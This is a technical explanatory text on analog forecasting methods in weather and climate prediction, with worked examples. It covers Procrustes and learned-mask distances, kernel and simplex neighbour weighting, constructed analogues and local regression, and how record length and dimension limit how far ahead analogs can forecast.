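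Because the cosines are squared, reversing the direction of motion doesn't change $L$. A library state at (1, 0) moving left, away from where the target is heading, also gets $L=0.005$. This seldom matters when the vectors determine the full state, since nearby states then have nearly the same velocity. It can matter when the record is incomplete, just as a single gauge reading can't show whether the tide is rising or falling.

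### Procrustes distance

McDermott and Wikle wanted analogs whose trajectories have the same shape as the target's, and they doubted that Euclidean distance always finds them. They chose Procrustes distance, which comes from the statistical study of shapes. It measures the mismatch that remains after one object has been moved, rotated and rescaled to fit another as well as possible. They keep the target matrix fixed and adjust each library matrix to fit it.

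If each month is a point whose coordinates are the pattern coefficients, the standard algorithm is as follows:

1. Subtract from each row of $\mathbf{B}$ its average over the $q$ months, and do the same for $\mathbf{C}$. Call the results $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{C}}$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}\tilde{\mathbf{C}}' = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{D}\mathbf{V}'$. Here $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are orthonormal, meaning that they rotate or reflect without stretching, and $\mathbf{D}$ is diagonal with no negative entries.
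3. Set the rotation to $\mathbf{R}=\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}'$.
4. Set the scale to $\theta_2 = \operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{D})/\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{C}}\rVert^2$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries.
5. The distance is $d = \lVert \tilde{\mathbf{B}} - \theta_2\,\mathbf{R}\,\tilde{\mathbf{C}}\rVert$.

The third step works because the best rotation is the one that maximises $\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{R}\tilde{\mathbf{C}}\tilde{\mathbf{B}}')$, which equals $\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{U}'\mathbf{R}\mathbf{V}\mathbf{D})$. No diagonal entry of the orthonormal matrix $\mathbf{U}'\mathbf{R}\mathbf{V}$ can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when that matrix is the identity. Substituting the solution gives a shortcut:

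$$d^2 = \lVert\tilde{\mathbf{B}}\rVert^2 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{D})^2}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{C}}\rVert^2}.$$

The formula in McDermott and Wikle's preprint uses the same decomposition, which gives a 12-by-12 rotation for 12 patterns, but it puts the rotation on the right, as $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{R}$. With four months, $\mathbf{C}$ is 12 by 4, so that product is undefined. It is defined only if the embedding is 12 months long. The same mismatch appears in the appendix to *A Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Analog Forecasting Model for Count Data* (McDermott, Wikle and Millspaugh, 2017), which models waterfowl counts. The matrices there have 16 rows and between 30 and 60 columns.

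The likely cause is a mixture of two conventions. Statistics textbooks usually give each point a row. In that layout the rotation belongs on the right, but the decomposition must be of $\tilde{\mathbf{C}}'\tilde{\mathbf{B}}$. Both papers also subtract column means, which fits the textbook layout, but in an embedding matrix with one column per month, a column mean averages over unrelated patterns. The program behind the published forecasts must have used a calculation that runs, but the formulas don't show which one.

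The final scaling has a smaller problem. McDermott and Wikle divide the distance by the size of the library matrix to bring it between 0 and 1, but this can give values above 1. It also makes a past period with large anomalies seem closer than one with small anomalies and an equally similar shape. Dividing by the size of the target matrix would guarantee a distance between 0 and 1.

### Warm events that match cold ones

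Reversing every sign is an orthonormal transformation, since it multiplies by $-\mathbf{I}$, the negative of the identity matrix. Procrustes distance therefore cannot tell a sequence from its mirror image. The previous section's four stations provide an example. Their two pattern coefficients were (2, 3) this month and (1, 1) last month, and a library period with the opposite anomalies has every sign reversed:

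$$\mathbf{B} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{C} = \begin{bmatrix} -2 & -1 \\ -3 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the centring, which would not alter the conclusion because a matrix and its negative are still exact opposites after it. Then

$$\mathbf{B}\mathbf{C}' = -\begin{bmatrix} 5 & 7 \\ 7 & 10 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the right, without its minus sign, is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so its decomposition is $\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{D}\mathbf{Q}'$. Moving the minus sign into the last factor gives $\mathbf{U}=\mathbf{Q}$ and $\mathbf{V}=-\mathbf{Q}$, so $\mathbf{R}=-\mathbf{I}$. The trace of $\mathbf{D}$ and $\lVert\mathbf{C}\rVert^2$ are both 15, so the scale is 1. The adjusted library matrix therefore equals the target, and the distance is zero.

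The Euclidean distance between the target and its cold mirror image is 7.7. A warm period that differs from the target in a single entry, with a 2 in place of the 3, has a Euclidean distance of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0.45. Procrustes distance would rank the cold mirror image ahead of this nearly identical warm period. Under this measure, a strong El Niño (a warming of the tropical Pacific) could have an equally strong La Niña (a cooling) as its nearest neighbour.

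Forbidding reflections does not solve this, because reversing the signs of an even number of coordinates is a proper rotation, and the two studies use 12 and 16 patterns. Putting the rotation on the right still allows the sign reversal, and it adds a problem because it mixes months instead of patterns. Reversing the order of four months is such a rotation, so a sequence would also be at distance zero from its own reversal, and a warming Pacific could match a cooling one.

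Rotating on the left also discards where the warmth is. A quarter turn in the example changes "warm everywhere" into "warm in the west and cool in the east". When there are at least as many patterns as months, two sequences are at distance zero whenever their months have the same relative sizes and the same angles between them, whatever the maps look like. Centring also removes the average level, so a Pacific that stays two degrees too warm for four months becomes the same as one that stays two degrees too cold.

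The Bayesian analog model averages the successors as they were recorded, without reversing those of mirror images. Reversing them would make mirror images useful, at least in a system that responds linearly, but McDermott and Wikle cite evidence that North American rainfall does not respond linearly to Pacific temperatures.

They nevertheless report that Procrustes distance improved prediction skill over Euclidean distance in the soil-moisture application. They give no figures, so nobody can judge the size of the improvement or whether it held in all nine districts. The program may have computed something better behaved than the printed formula. A flawed distance could also lower the average error. If warm and cold events both enter the forecast, their successors partly cancel and the forecast moves toward the long-term average, which is often a safe prediction when the signal is weak. Publishing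 the scores for both distances and counting how many of the chosen neighbours had the wrong sign would show which explanation is right.

To compare shape without strength, a forecaster can keep the scaling factor and drop the rotation. The best scaling factor is $\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{B}'\mathbf{C})/\lVert\mathbf{C}\rVert^2$, which is negative for a mirror image. Setting negative factors to zero puts every mirror image at the greatest possible distance.

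### A learned map of weights

With enough data, a forecaster can estimate a weight for every point on a map. Jamin Rader and Elizabeth Barnes introduced such a method in 2023 for forecasts from a season to a decade ahead. *AI-Informed Model-Analogs* (Landsberg, Newman and Barnes, 2025) applied it to lead times of weeks to about two months.

The network that learns the weights is very simple. It takes two global maps, multiplies both by the same grid of weights $w_i$, called a mask, and computes the mean squared difference over the $n$ grid points. A single linear layer turns this into a prediction of how different the two outcomes will be in the region of interest:

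$$\widehat{\Delta} = a\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2\,(x_i-x_i')^2 + b, \qquad a \ge 0 .$$

Training adjusts the mask until the predicted differences are as close as possible to the actual ones. The weights must average 1, so the network can only redistribute weight. The weighted distance is the same one Fraedrich and Rückert used, with $G_i$ proportional to $w_i^2$, but the training uses the outcomes of many randomly chosen pairs instead of two neighbours per state. Fitting this many weights requires far more data than the observed record holds, so Landsberg and colleagues took their data from climate model simulations. They used 19 simulations as the library and 14 others to supply targets, ten of which were used for training. They ran a second test on data from 1940 to 2024 in ERA5, a reconstruction of the real atmosphere.

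One task was to predict summer temperature in the midwestern United States a month ahead. The baselines included analogs matched over the whole globe, analogs matched only over the Midwest, persistence, and climatology, which always predicts the long-term average. Landsberg and colleagues define skill as the fraction by which a forecast's error is smaller than climatology's. When error was measured as the average absolute error, the mask raised skill over the baselines by 17% in the simulations and 51% in ERA5.

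The 51% gain is small in absolute terms. Skill in ERA5 was 0.068, which means an error about 7% smaller than climatology's, so the best baseline had a skill of about 0.045. For the 15% of months with the most extreme predictions, skill rose to 0.24. Other models also had low skill at this range. In a rough comparison, with different years and slightly different lead times, an American operational model scored 0.14 at half a month and 0.085 at a month and a half, while two Canadian models scored close to zero or below.

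The other main task was to predict whether winter winds high over the North Atlantic would be weak, average or strong. The mask improved skill at naming the right category by 6% in the simulations and only 1% in ERA5. It improved the skill of the predicted probabilities by 19% and 13%, respectively.

A mask also shows which places the distance depends on. For Midwest temperatures, the largest weights were over the central United States, with others across the northern mid-latitudes and around Indonesia. Landsberg and colleagues suggest that the local weights reflect the influence of soil moisture on summer heat. For the Atlantic winds, they set parts of the mask to zero. Removing surface temperature reduced skill more than removing the winds did, and removing the smallest weights improved skill slightly.

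The same mask applies to every target, so it can't give the tropical Pacific more weight during an El Niño than in a quiet year. It also depends on the climate model, so if the model exaggerates the link between two regions, the mask will too.

### Rainfall in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong Observatory uses analogs to predict daily rainfall up to nine days ahead. Its system takes a map from the European weather centre's computer forecast, finds past days whose weather resembled it, and looks up how much rain fell in Hong Kong on those days. *Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* (Tsoi, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version that measures resemblance differently.

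The system represents each day as 60 maps of East Asia, showing ten quantities, such as humidity and wind, at six heights each. Grid points near Hong Kong count more, and the weight falls by about half at a distance of seven degrees. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it, reduces each map to a short vector. To compare two days, the system computes the mean squared difference between their vectors for each map, then takes a weighted sum of the 60 results.

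Like EOF analysis, the autoencoder keeps whatever helps to reproduce the maps, whether or not it is related to rain. The 60 weights compensate for this. Tsoi and colleagues chose them by running thousands of trials on the days from 2017 to 2020, looking for weights under which the single best analog had the right category of rainfall. Relative humidity about 1.5 kilometres up received a weight of 0.987, and the height of the lowest pressure level received 0.001.

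The baseline was the Observatory's earlier system, which uses hand-designed scores to compare pressure patterns and humidity. Over three years from May 2019, the new system correctly forecast 38 of 73 days with heavy rain (at least 25 millimetres) one day ahead, compared with 16 of 74 for the old one. Nine days ahead, it correctly forecast 18 of 73, compared with 10 of 74. The new system also had a smaller share of false warnings of heavy rain one day ahead, 43% compared with 52% for the old system.

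It did worse on dry days, correctly predicting 78% of them one day ahead, compared with 84%. Across all four categories, from no rain to heavy rain, it was right on 69% of days at one day ahead, compared with 66%. At nine days ahead, it was right on 57%, compared with 58%. The gain is therefore mostly in heavy rain, which matters most to the public.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the new distance. Twenty of the 36 test months fall in the period used to choose the weights, which favours the new system. The new system also has a longer library and more variables, and combines its 25 best analogs by a different rule. That rule divides each rainfall category's share of the 25 analogs by its share of all days, then multiplies the weight of each analog in the category by the square of the result. Heavy rain falls on 7% of days, so if five of the 25 analogs are heavy-rain days,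 each has its weight multiplied by about eight. This rule would produce more forecasts of heavy rain even if the distance had stayed the same.

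## Choosing neighbours and weighting them

A distance ranks the past periods, but the forecaster still has to decide how many of them to use and how much each should count. If the $m$ chosen analogs have successors $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the forecast is usually a weighted sum,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, y_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i = 1 .$$

Suppose the three closest analogs lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from the target, and their successors are 1.0, 1.4 and −0.6. The forecast is 1.0 if the nearest analog gets all the weight, and 0.6 if all three are weighted equally.

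### Few neighbours or many

A successor depends partly on what its analog shares with the target and partly on things peculiar to that past period, such as measurement errors and unrecorded variables. If the peculiar part is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the forecast has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$. This equals $\sigma^2$ for a single analog and $\sigma^2/m$ for $m$ equally weighted ones, so $1/\sum w_i^2$ is an effective number of neighbours.

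Each added analog is less like the target than those already chosen. Averaging doesn't remove the error this causes, because the successors of dissimilar states differ systematically from the target's future. If every state in the library counts equally, the forecast is the long-term average regardless of the target.

A long and precise record needs little averaging. Garland and Bradley applied the single-analog method to measurements of a fluctuating far-infrared laser. Its errors were about 8.5 times smaller than those of a persistence forecast and about 6.5 times smaller than those of ARIMA, a standard linear method. A short record with a weak signal, such as the Iowa soil-moisture data, has more noise to average out.

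Averaging also lowers the expected squared error when the analogs contain no information. A useless analog's successor is a random draw from the record, so its expected squared error is twice the variance of the quantity being forecast. The average of $m$ independent draws has an expected squared error of $1 + 1/m$ times the variance. A lower error from averaging several analogs than from using one is therefore weak evidence that the extra analogs were good.

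### Simplex projection

George Sugihara and Robert May's method of 1990, called simplex projection, sets the number of neighbours at $q+1$, where $q$ is the embedding length. This is the smallest number of points that can enclose another point in $q$ dimensions: two on a line, three on a plane, four in ordinary space. The weights fall exponentially with distance,

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/s}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/s}},$$

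where $s$ is a typical distance for that target. Published versions define it differently. *Empirical dynamic modelling and enhanced causal analysis of short-length Culex abundance timeseries*, a study of mosquito numbers, uses the mean distance of the neighbours, which gives a forecast of 0.84 in the three-analog example. *Detecting alternative attractors in ecosystem dynamics* uses the distance of the nearest neighbour, which gives 0.94.

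A state's neighbours need not be close to it in time. *Explaining empirical dynamic modelling using verbal, graphical and mathematical approaches* gives an example that predicts the 40th value of a series from the states at times 11, 43 and 98. The last two come after the predicted value, which is acceptable when studying a system, but a real forecast can use only past states.

Sugihara and May applied the method to records of measles, chickenpox and marine phytoplankton to distinguish chaos from measurement error, since either can make a series look irregular. In a chaotic series, similar states soon separate, so forecasts get much worse as the lead time grows. If the irregularity comes from measurement error, forecasts are about equally good at every lead time.

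Park, Sugihara and Deyle (2026), in *Empirical Dynamic Modeling*, a guide to software for these methods, show the chaotic pattern with the tent map, a simple equation that produces chaos. With a library of 100 values and two lags, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.96 one step ahead, 0.68 at three steps and 0.23 at five. They warn that purely random series with some persistence can also be predictable. Forecasts of such series get worse with lead time too, so a decline in skill does not prove chaos.

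The same disease can also be more predictable in one place than in another. According to *Measles as a case study in nonlinear forecasting and chaos*, measles before mass vaccination was relatively predictable from its own past in England and Wales, where epidemics mostly came every two years. It was less predictable in New York City, where the interval between epidemics varied from one to three years.

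Tying the number of neighbours to $q$ leaves one fewer parameter to choose but makes some results harder to interpret. On the tent map, the correlation one step ahead rose from 0.85 at $q=1$ to 0.96 at $q=2$, then fell steadily to 0.58 at $q=10$. Analysts use such a peak to choose the embedding length. But the forecasts at $q=10$ also averaged 11 neighbours, compared with three at $q=2$, from a library of only 100 values, so the extra neighbours may explain some of the decline, rather than the longer vectors.

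### Gaussian kernel weights

A kernel is a function that turns distance into weight. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which after normalisation gives

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i^2/2\theta_1)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j^2/2\theta_1)} .$$

The bandwidth $\theta_1$ sets how quickly weight falls with distance. With $\theta_1 = 0.05$, the three exponentials in the example are 0.670, 0.407 and 0.082. Dividing each by their sum, 1.159, gives weights of 0.58, 0.35 and 0.07 and a forecast of 1.03. Other bandwidths give other forecasts from the same three analogs:

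| $\theta_1$ | Weights | Effective number of neighbours | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.77, 0.22, 0.00 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.07 | 2.2 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.31 | 3.0 | 0.63 |

A very small bandwidth gives the single-analog forecast, and a very large one gives the plain average. As the bandwidth increases between these extremes, the forecast rises and then falls, because the analog with the successor 1.4 gains weight before the more distant one with −0.6. Forecasters can choose $\theta_1$ by testing it on past cases, while McDermott and Wikle put priors on both $\theta_1$ and $m$.

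Kernel weights change smoothly as the target changes, which removes the jumps of the single-analog method, but Zhao and Giannakis point out that the resulting forecast is too smooth. Suppose the nearest analog in the example were at distance 0 from the target and the state were complete, so that the correct forecast was 1.0. With $\theta_1 = 1$, the kernel forecast would still be 0.64, because the other two analogs would keep nearly all their weight.

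A fixed bandwidth has a less obvious fault when the library contains no good match. Suppose each distance in the example were 2 larger, giving 2.2, 2.3 and 2.5. All three analogs are now almost equally poor, yet with $\theta_1 = 0.05$ the nearest one receives 99% of the weight. The Gaussian kernel depends on squared distance, so the same small gap between two analogs matters more when both are far away. The forecast therefore relies on a single analog when averaging would help most. Simplex projection avoids this by dividing each distance by a typical distance $s$. With $s$ equal to the nearest distance, the weights would be 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. Kernel forecasts can get a similar effect by using a wider bandwidth where the library is sparse.

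To reduce the smoothing, Zhao and Giannakis use a method called Laplacian pyramids:

1. Forecast every library state with a wide kernel, leaving that state out of its own forecast.
2. Compute the errors.
3. Forecast the errors with a narrower kernel and add the result to the original forecast.
4. Repeat with ever narrower kernels, and stop when the error on the library begins to rise.

The wide kernels capture the broad relationship between present and future, and the narrow ones add whatever local detail the library can support.

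### Constructed analogues and linear regression

If no past state is close to the target, a forecaster can try to approximate the target by combining several past states. Huug van den Dool proposed this "constructed analogue" in 1994 for small libraries. The forecaster chooses the weights that bring $\sum w_i \mathbf{x}_i$ as close as possible to the target $\mathbf{x}^*$, then applies the same weights to the successors of those past states. Unlike kernel weights, these weights can be negative.

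Applying this to the example requires the analogs' positions as well as their distances. Suppose the state is a single number, the target is 0, and the analogs are at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. No average of these with positive weights can equal 0, but one with weights of 1.29, 0.57 and −0.86, which add up to 1, does. Applying the same weights to the successors gives a forecast of 2.6.

Ordinary linear regression gives the same number. The least-squares line through the points (0.2, 1.0), (0.3, 1.4) and (0.5, −0.6) has a slope of −6 and a value of 2.6 at 0. Michael Tippett and Timothy DelSole proved in 2013 that constructed analogues and linear regression are equivalent in this way.

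The reason fits in one line of algebra. Put the library states in the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$ and their successors in the columns of $\mathbf{Y}$. Let $\mathbf{X}^{+}$ be the pseudoinverse of $\mathbf{X}$, the matrix that solves least-squares problems and picks the smallest solution when there are several. The constructed analogue has weights $\mathbf{X}^{+}\mathbf{x}^*$, while regression has coefficients $\mathbf{Y}\mathbf{X}^{+}$, so the two forecasts are

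$$\mathbf{Y}\,(\mathbf{X}^{+}\mathbf{x}^*) = (\mathbf{Y}\mathbf{X}^{+})\,\mathbf{x}^* .$$

To give the line an intercept, as in the example, one adds an extra coordinate equal to 1 to every state.

The method fits one linear rule to all the states it is given, so despite its name, it does not favour past states that resemble the present. In the example, the most distant analog has a larger absolute weight than the middle one. McDermott and Wikle conclude that the method has the same weaknesses as regression when the system is highly nonlinear.

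### When the analogs lie to one side

Regression works better on nonlinear systems when it uses only the target's neighbours, because a curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Platzer and colleagues use this idea to compare three ways of forecasting from the same analogs and weights.

Let $\mathbf{J}$ be the matrix that describes how a small change in the present state alters the state after the lead time. With a single variable it is just a slope. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0 = \sum w_i \mathbf{x}_i$ be the weighted mean of the analogs themselves. If the library follows the same rule as the system being forecast, the error of the weighted mean of the successors is approximately

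$$\mathbf{J}\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_0 - \mathbf{x}^*) .$$

This is close to zero if the analogs surround the target evenly, because their differences from it cancel, but the differences add up if the analogs lie mostly to one side. The $q+1$ neighbours of simplex projection could enclose the target, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

For instance, if a system's state doubles over the lead time and the target is 1.0, the correct forecast is 2.0. The analogs are 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, at the same distances as before, and their successors are 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0. The weights for $\theta_1 = 0.05$ give a forecast of 2.51. The weighted mean of the analogs is 1.26, which is 0.26 too high, and the system doubles this to an error of 0.51.

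One improvement is to average the changes instead of the successors and add the result to the target. The forecast is then $1.0 + 1.26 = 2.26$, and in general the error is approximately $(\mathbf{J} - \mathbf{I})(\boldsymbol{\mu}_0 - \mathbf{x}^*)$. At short lead times the system has hardly changed, so $\mathbf{J}$ is close to the identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ and the error is nearly zero. At long lead times this version can be worse than the plain weighted mean. With one variable it is better only if the slope is above one half, and the slope is near zero when the present has little influence on the future. The matched and forecast variables must also be the same, so this version cannot predict soil moisture from sea temperatures.

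The other improvement is to fit a weighted linear regression to the analogs and their successors. If $\mathbf{S}$ is the fitted slope, the forecast becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{\text{linear}} = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{y}_i + \mathbf{S}\,(\mathbf{x}^* - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0) .$$

In the doubling example, $\mathbf{S} = 2$, so the correction is −0.51 and the forecast is exactly 2.0. In general, an error remains if the true relationship is curved or if the library follows a different rule from the system being forecast. A local linear forecast can also be more extreme than anything in the record, whereas a mean with positive weights always lies between the lowest and highest successors and so can never forecast a record drought.

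### The cost of fitting a slope

Weighted regression can go wrong with the original three successors. With the analogs at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and $\theta_1 = 0.05$, it has a slope of −3.2 and forecasts 1.85 at the target, well above all three successors. If the middle analog were at −0.3 instead, the forecast would be 1.09, close to the weighted mean of 1.03. The distances and successors are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only distances and successors cannot distinguish the two cases.

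The 1.85 is unreliable. A local linear forecast is also a weighted sum of the successors, and here its weights are 1.82, −0.23 and −0.59. The sum of their squares is about eight times that of the kernel weights, so the noise variance is about eight times as large. The fit removes the error from one-sided analogs, but with only three analogs the added noise often outweighs that improvement.

More variables make this worse, because each needs its own slope. Platzer and colleagues tested the estimated slopes on an eight-variable version of the Lorenz-96 atmospheric model, using nine analogs per forecast, the minimum for a regression with eight slopes and an intercept. In the case they show in detail, the root-mean-square error of the slope matrix was 2.66. Reducing the analogs to the EOFs that accounted for 95% of their variance lowered it to 0.19, and predicting each variable from only itself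 and its two neighbours on either side lowered it to 0.095. Over 20,000 test states, ordinary regression's results varied the most, though it occasionally gave the most accurate slopes.

Poor slope estimates don't always spoil the forecast. On the attractor of Lorenz's three equations, the analogs lie almost in a plane, so regression can't estimate the slope in the direction perpendicular to it. But the target also lies near that plane, so the forecast hardly depends on that slope.

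For the Iowa forecasts, a regression on all 48 sea-temperature coefficients would need more than half of the years on record as neighbours, so it would hardly be local. A weighted mean is more practical there, despite its bias, because it has no slopes to estimate.

Local fits have worked well with longer records and fewer variables. Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, used local approximations in lagged coordinates to make short-term forecasts of simulated chaos and laboratory fluids. Sugihara's later S-map method fits a linear rule to the whole library for each target, with one setting that controls how much extra weight nearby states get. When that setting is zero, all states count equally and the S-map is an ordinary linear autoregression.

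Park and colleagues tried the S-map on a noisy version of the tent map. The correlation was 0.71 with nearly equal weights, 0.75 with moderately local ones and 0.68 with the most local ones they tried. The initial improvement suggests the system is nonlinear. Skill declines with the most local weights because too few states are left to fit the line reliably.

### Kernel ensembles against single analogs

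Zhao and Giannakis compared weighted ensembles of analogs with single analogs on two simulated systems, including the six-variable atmosphere they also used to test the cone kernel. For that system, their ensemble used the cone kernel with the ten nearest neighbours and two rounds of the pyramid procedure. It had a lower root-mean-square error than the other methods beyond about 60 days, and a higher correlation with the truth at lead times up to 300 days. The constructed analogue did worse than the other analog methods. With 10,000 library states and only six variables, infinitely many sets of weights match the target, and the set chosen by least squares may not forecast well.

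In a repeat of the test with only two of the six variables observed, all the methods did much worse when they matched single days. With embedding vectors of 22 daily values, the methods recovered nearly all the lost skill, and the kernel ensemble was again the best.

The other system was the North Pacific in CCSM3, a detailed climate model. Each embedding vector combined 24 monthly sea temperature maps of 6,671 points each, or 160,104 numbers in all. Zhao and Giannakis used 400 simulated years as the library and the next 400 for testing. They forecast two slowly varying patterns. One corresponds to the Pacific decadal oscillation, a horseshoe-shaped temperature anomaly east of Japan with the opposite anomaly along the North American coast. The other is related to El Niño.

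Besides the pyramids, they used the Nyström method, which represents the quantity to be forecast as a sum of smooth functions derived from the kernel. The table shows how many months ahead each forecast kept a correlation of at least 0.5 with the outcome, a common threshold for a useful forecast.

| Forecast | Decadal pattern | El Niño pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ensemble, Nyström | 32 months | 22 months |
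| Kernel ensemble, pyramids | 30 months | 22 months |
| Persistence | 25 months | 9 months |

Single analogs did not beat persistence on the decadal pattern at short or long lead times, and on the El Niño pattern they beat it only beyond about ten months. The constructed analogue had a correlation below 0.5 even at a lead time of zero, where it only had to reproduce the present. Choosing the single analog with the cone kernel instead of Euclidean distance made almost no difference here, so the gain came from combining analogs.

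Correlation is better evidence for that gain than squared error, which averaging reduces even when the analogs are useless. But the comparison is still biased towards the kernel methods. Zhao and Giannakis derived the two patterns from the cone kernel, which picks out smooth, slowly changing quantities. They also used the Nyström method to calculate the "true" values in the test years, so the Nyström forecast starts with no error. A single analog starts with a substantial error, because even the best match in 400 years reproduces the present pattern poorly. Zhao and Giannakis note that other studies often adjust the scores to remove this initial error, which would make single analogs look better. The comparison with persistence is fairer, since persistence also starts from the correct value.

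They also tested a library drawn from an imperfect model. The library was 800 years of the same simulation, and they used it to forecast 500 years of a version with a finer atmospheric grid. The kernel forecasts of the decadal pattern were useful for 30 months, compared with 24 for persistence, and those of the El Niño pattern were again useful for more than twice as long as persistence. However, the two versions had the same ocean resolution, so they probably resembled each other more than either resembles the real Pacific.

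## Record length, error growth and how far ahead analogs can see

Weights and kernels can only improve how a forecast uses the neighbours in its library. Zhao and Giannakis searched hundreds of simulated years, whereas the Iowa soil-moisture forecasts use 94 real ones. How much a longer record would help depends on how much closer the nearest analog gets as the library grows, and on how fast the remaining difference grows once the forecast begins.

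### Distance and dimension

Suppose the library holds $N$ independent states, scattered over an attractor with $d$ effective dimensions, and two random states typically lie a distance $R$ apart. The chance that a given library state falls within a distance $r$ of the target is about $(r/R)^d$, just as the area of a disc grows with the square of its radius and the volume of a ball with the cube. On average, then, $N(r/R)^d$ states lie that close. The nearest analog lies roughly where this number reaches one:

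$$r_1 \approx R\,N^{-1/d}.$$

In $d$ dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest analog takes $2^d$ times as many states. The factor is 4 in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve, so a forecaster with 50 years of twelve-dimensional data would need about 200,000 years of it.

The effective dimension is the number of independent ways the states vary, which is usually far smaller than the number of measurements in each state. A record also contains fewer independent states than readings, because consecutive readings resemble each other. In *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021) studied five years of hourly winds at 8,190 grid points over the sea around Brittany. They estimated an average dimension of about 13 and counted the roughly 40,000 hours as only 1,500 to 3,000 independent states.

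They also derive the distribution of the distance to every neighbour, not just the nearest. With distances in units of $R$, the number of library states within $r$ of the target follows a Poisson distribution with mean $Nr^d$. The $k$-th nearest analog is farther away than $r$ whenever fewer than $k$ states lie within $r$, so

$$P(r_k > r) = e^{-Nr^d}\sum_{s=0}^{k-1}\frac{(Nr^d)^s}{s!}.$$

On average, $r_k$ is close to $(k/N)^{1/d}$. For a library of 94 states, such as one November from each of 94 years, this gives the following distances, as fractions of the typical distance between two random states:

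| Effective dimension | Nearest analog | Tenth nearest | Record needed to halve the distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 4 times as long |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 32 times as long |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 4,096 times as long |

In two dimensions, the tenth neighbour is about three times as far away as the nearest, so averaging ten analogs brings in much poorer matches. In twelve dimensions, it is only about 1.2 times as far away, so the extra neighbours are only slightly worse than the nearest, but none of them is a good match.

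A forecaster who needs many close analogs therefore has to describe the state with fewer patterns. In an example from Platzer and colleagues, the nearest analog in a library of 10,000 states is close enough only up to ten dimensions. If the 25th nearest must be equally close, the limit falls to about six dimensions.

### From distance to lead time

In a chaotic system, a small difference grows roughly exponentially, as $r_1 e^{\lambda \tau}$, where $\lambda$ is the growth rate. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$, the longest useful lead time is

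$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{r_1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{\Delta}{R} + \frac{\ln N}{d}\right).$$

Only the last term depends on the record, so the lead time grows with the logarithm of the record's length, divided by $\lambda d$. Halving the initial distance adds one doubling time, $(\ln 2)/\lambda$. If errors double every 2.5 days and the system has twelve dimensions, a record twice as long adds five hours to the lead time, and a record 4,096 times as long adds 2.5 days.

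### Lorenz's search and the wait for a match

Lorenz ran into this limit in 1969 when he used analogs to measure error growth. His data were twice-daily heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere from 1963 to 1967. Dockery (1972) explains in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan* that Lorenz compared more than 400,000 pairs of states from different years whose calendar dates fell within a month of each other. Even the most similar pair differed by more than half the average difference. Lorenz estimated that finding a pair that differed by only half the average would require 140 years of data.

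The differences between the best pairs grew by nearly 10% a day, so small errors must double in eight days or less. To estimate how much less, Lorenz assumed that growth slows as the error $E$ approaches its maximum:

$$\frac{dE}{d\tau} = \lambda E\left(1 - \frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right).$$

This gave a doubling time of 2.5 days for very small errors. The numbers are consistent, since with that value of $\lambda$ an error at two-thirds of the maximum grows by just under 10% a day. But Lorenz had no pairs with small differences, so the 2.5-day estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

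Dockery, whose thesis Lorenz supervised, repeated the exercise with photographs of flow in a rotating tank of water, heated at the rim and cooled at the centre. Because the tank is symmetrical, a photograph can be rotated to find a better match, which should in effect enlarge the library. Rotating the photographs produced no additional good analogs. Differences between the closest of about 100 states doubled in 6.6 "days" (turns of the tank), and the same extrapolation gave a doubling time of 1.7 "days" for small errors.

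*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the well-known two-week limit on weather forecasts to a computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled in five days. The review also argues that prediction beyond two weeks is not impossible.

Van Den Dool (1994), in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?*, turned the problem round and asked how large a library must be to have a 95% chance of containing a good match. Setting $k=1$ in the Poisson formula gives

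$$N \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon^d},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable distance as a fraction of the typical one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, three dimensions require 3,000 independent states, and thirty require $3\times10^{30}$. Van den Dool's own estimate, as Landsberg and colleagues report it, is that matching the flow over the Northern Hemisphere to within observational error would take more than $10^{30}$ years of data. These figures describe a typical target. Platzer and colleagues cite work by Catherine Nicolis from 1998 showing that the wait varies greatly from one state to another, so some targets need a much larger library than the average suggests.

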